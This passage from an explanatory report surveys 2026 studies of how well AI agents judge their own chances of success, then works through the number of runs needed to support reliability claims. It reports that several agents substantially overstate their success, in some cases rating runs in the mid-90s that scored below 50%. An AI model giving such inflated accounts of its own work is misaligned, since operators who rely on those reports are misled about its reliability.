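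Deciding whether to stop a run partway through requires information about that particular attempt. In the same kind of replay, adding an early-stopping monitor to the task selection did not improve results. Simulated monitors began to help only at a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or about 0.93 with five million. Real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

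There is some stronger evidence that models can judge whether a particular attempt is right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and 0.78 on agent tasks. Two questions with the same score can still differ in difficulty, so this method controls for difficulty less tightly than repeating one task.

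The disagreement may be partly due to when confidence is measured. In *Last Step Matters*, stated confidence was nearly unrelated to success before an agent's last change of search direction. Five steps after that change, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5, and the pattern was the same for easy and hard questions. Confidence at the end of a long search may therefore be good enough for deciding whether to start again, even if confidence halfway through is little help in deciding whether to stop.

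### Frontier agents in 2026

Most of the detailed tests above used small or old models, but overconfidence is also common in stronger ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

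In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with each of three methods, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The average forecast was 13 to 15 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and 38 to 41 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B.

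Not all agents are overconfident, though. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, which grades programs with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Subtracting 20 points from every agent's estimate would have made Opus 5's estimates less accurate.

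The broadest comparison, Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), measured calibration and discrimination separately. It covered 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Princeton's *Key Findings* report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has changed differently across benchmarks and has sometimes got worse. A model that has learned its average success rate would show this pattern, but other changes would also produce it.

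### How many runs a reliability claim needs

Suppose the operators want to claim that the booking agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for certifying a stopping rule, so about 300 independent runs without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. If one run fails, they need more:

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
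|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To pass reliably, an agent needs a true success rate considerably higher than the claimed one. Even at a true rate of 99.9%, it would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

Checking a stated confidence takes even more runs, because only the cases with that confidence count. If the agent gives 99% confidence to one booking in ten, the operators need about 3,000 bookings to collect 299 with that confidence.

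These figures also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Three hundred attempts at one booking would reveal almost nothing about other bookings. The formula for correlated votes applies to correlated attempts as well. With m attempts at each of several tasks, and a correlation of ρ between outcomes on the same task, n runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

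independent ones. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' collections, differences between combinations of task and model accounted for about 70% of the variation in outcomes. With a ρ of 0.7, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are worth about 41 independent runs. No failures in those 300 attempts would support a claim of roughly 93%, not 99%.

The same problem affects published success rates. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 60 tasks with three attempts at each. Its leader, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of attempts. If all 180 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 7.3 percentage points, which the paper calls the optimistic case. If the three attempts at a task always had the same result, the margin would be about 12.7 points. The leaderboard doesn't publish results for each task, so readers can't work out where the true margin falls between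 these two figures.
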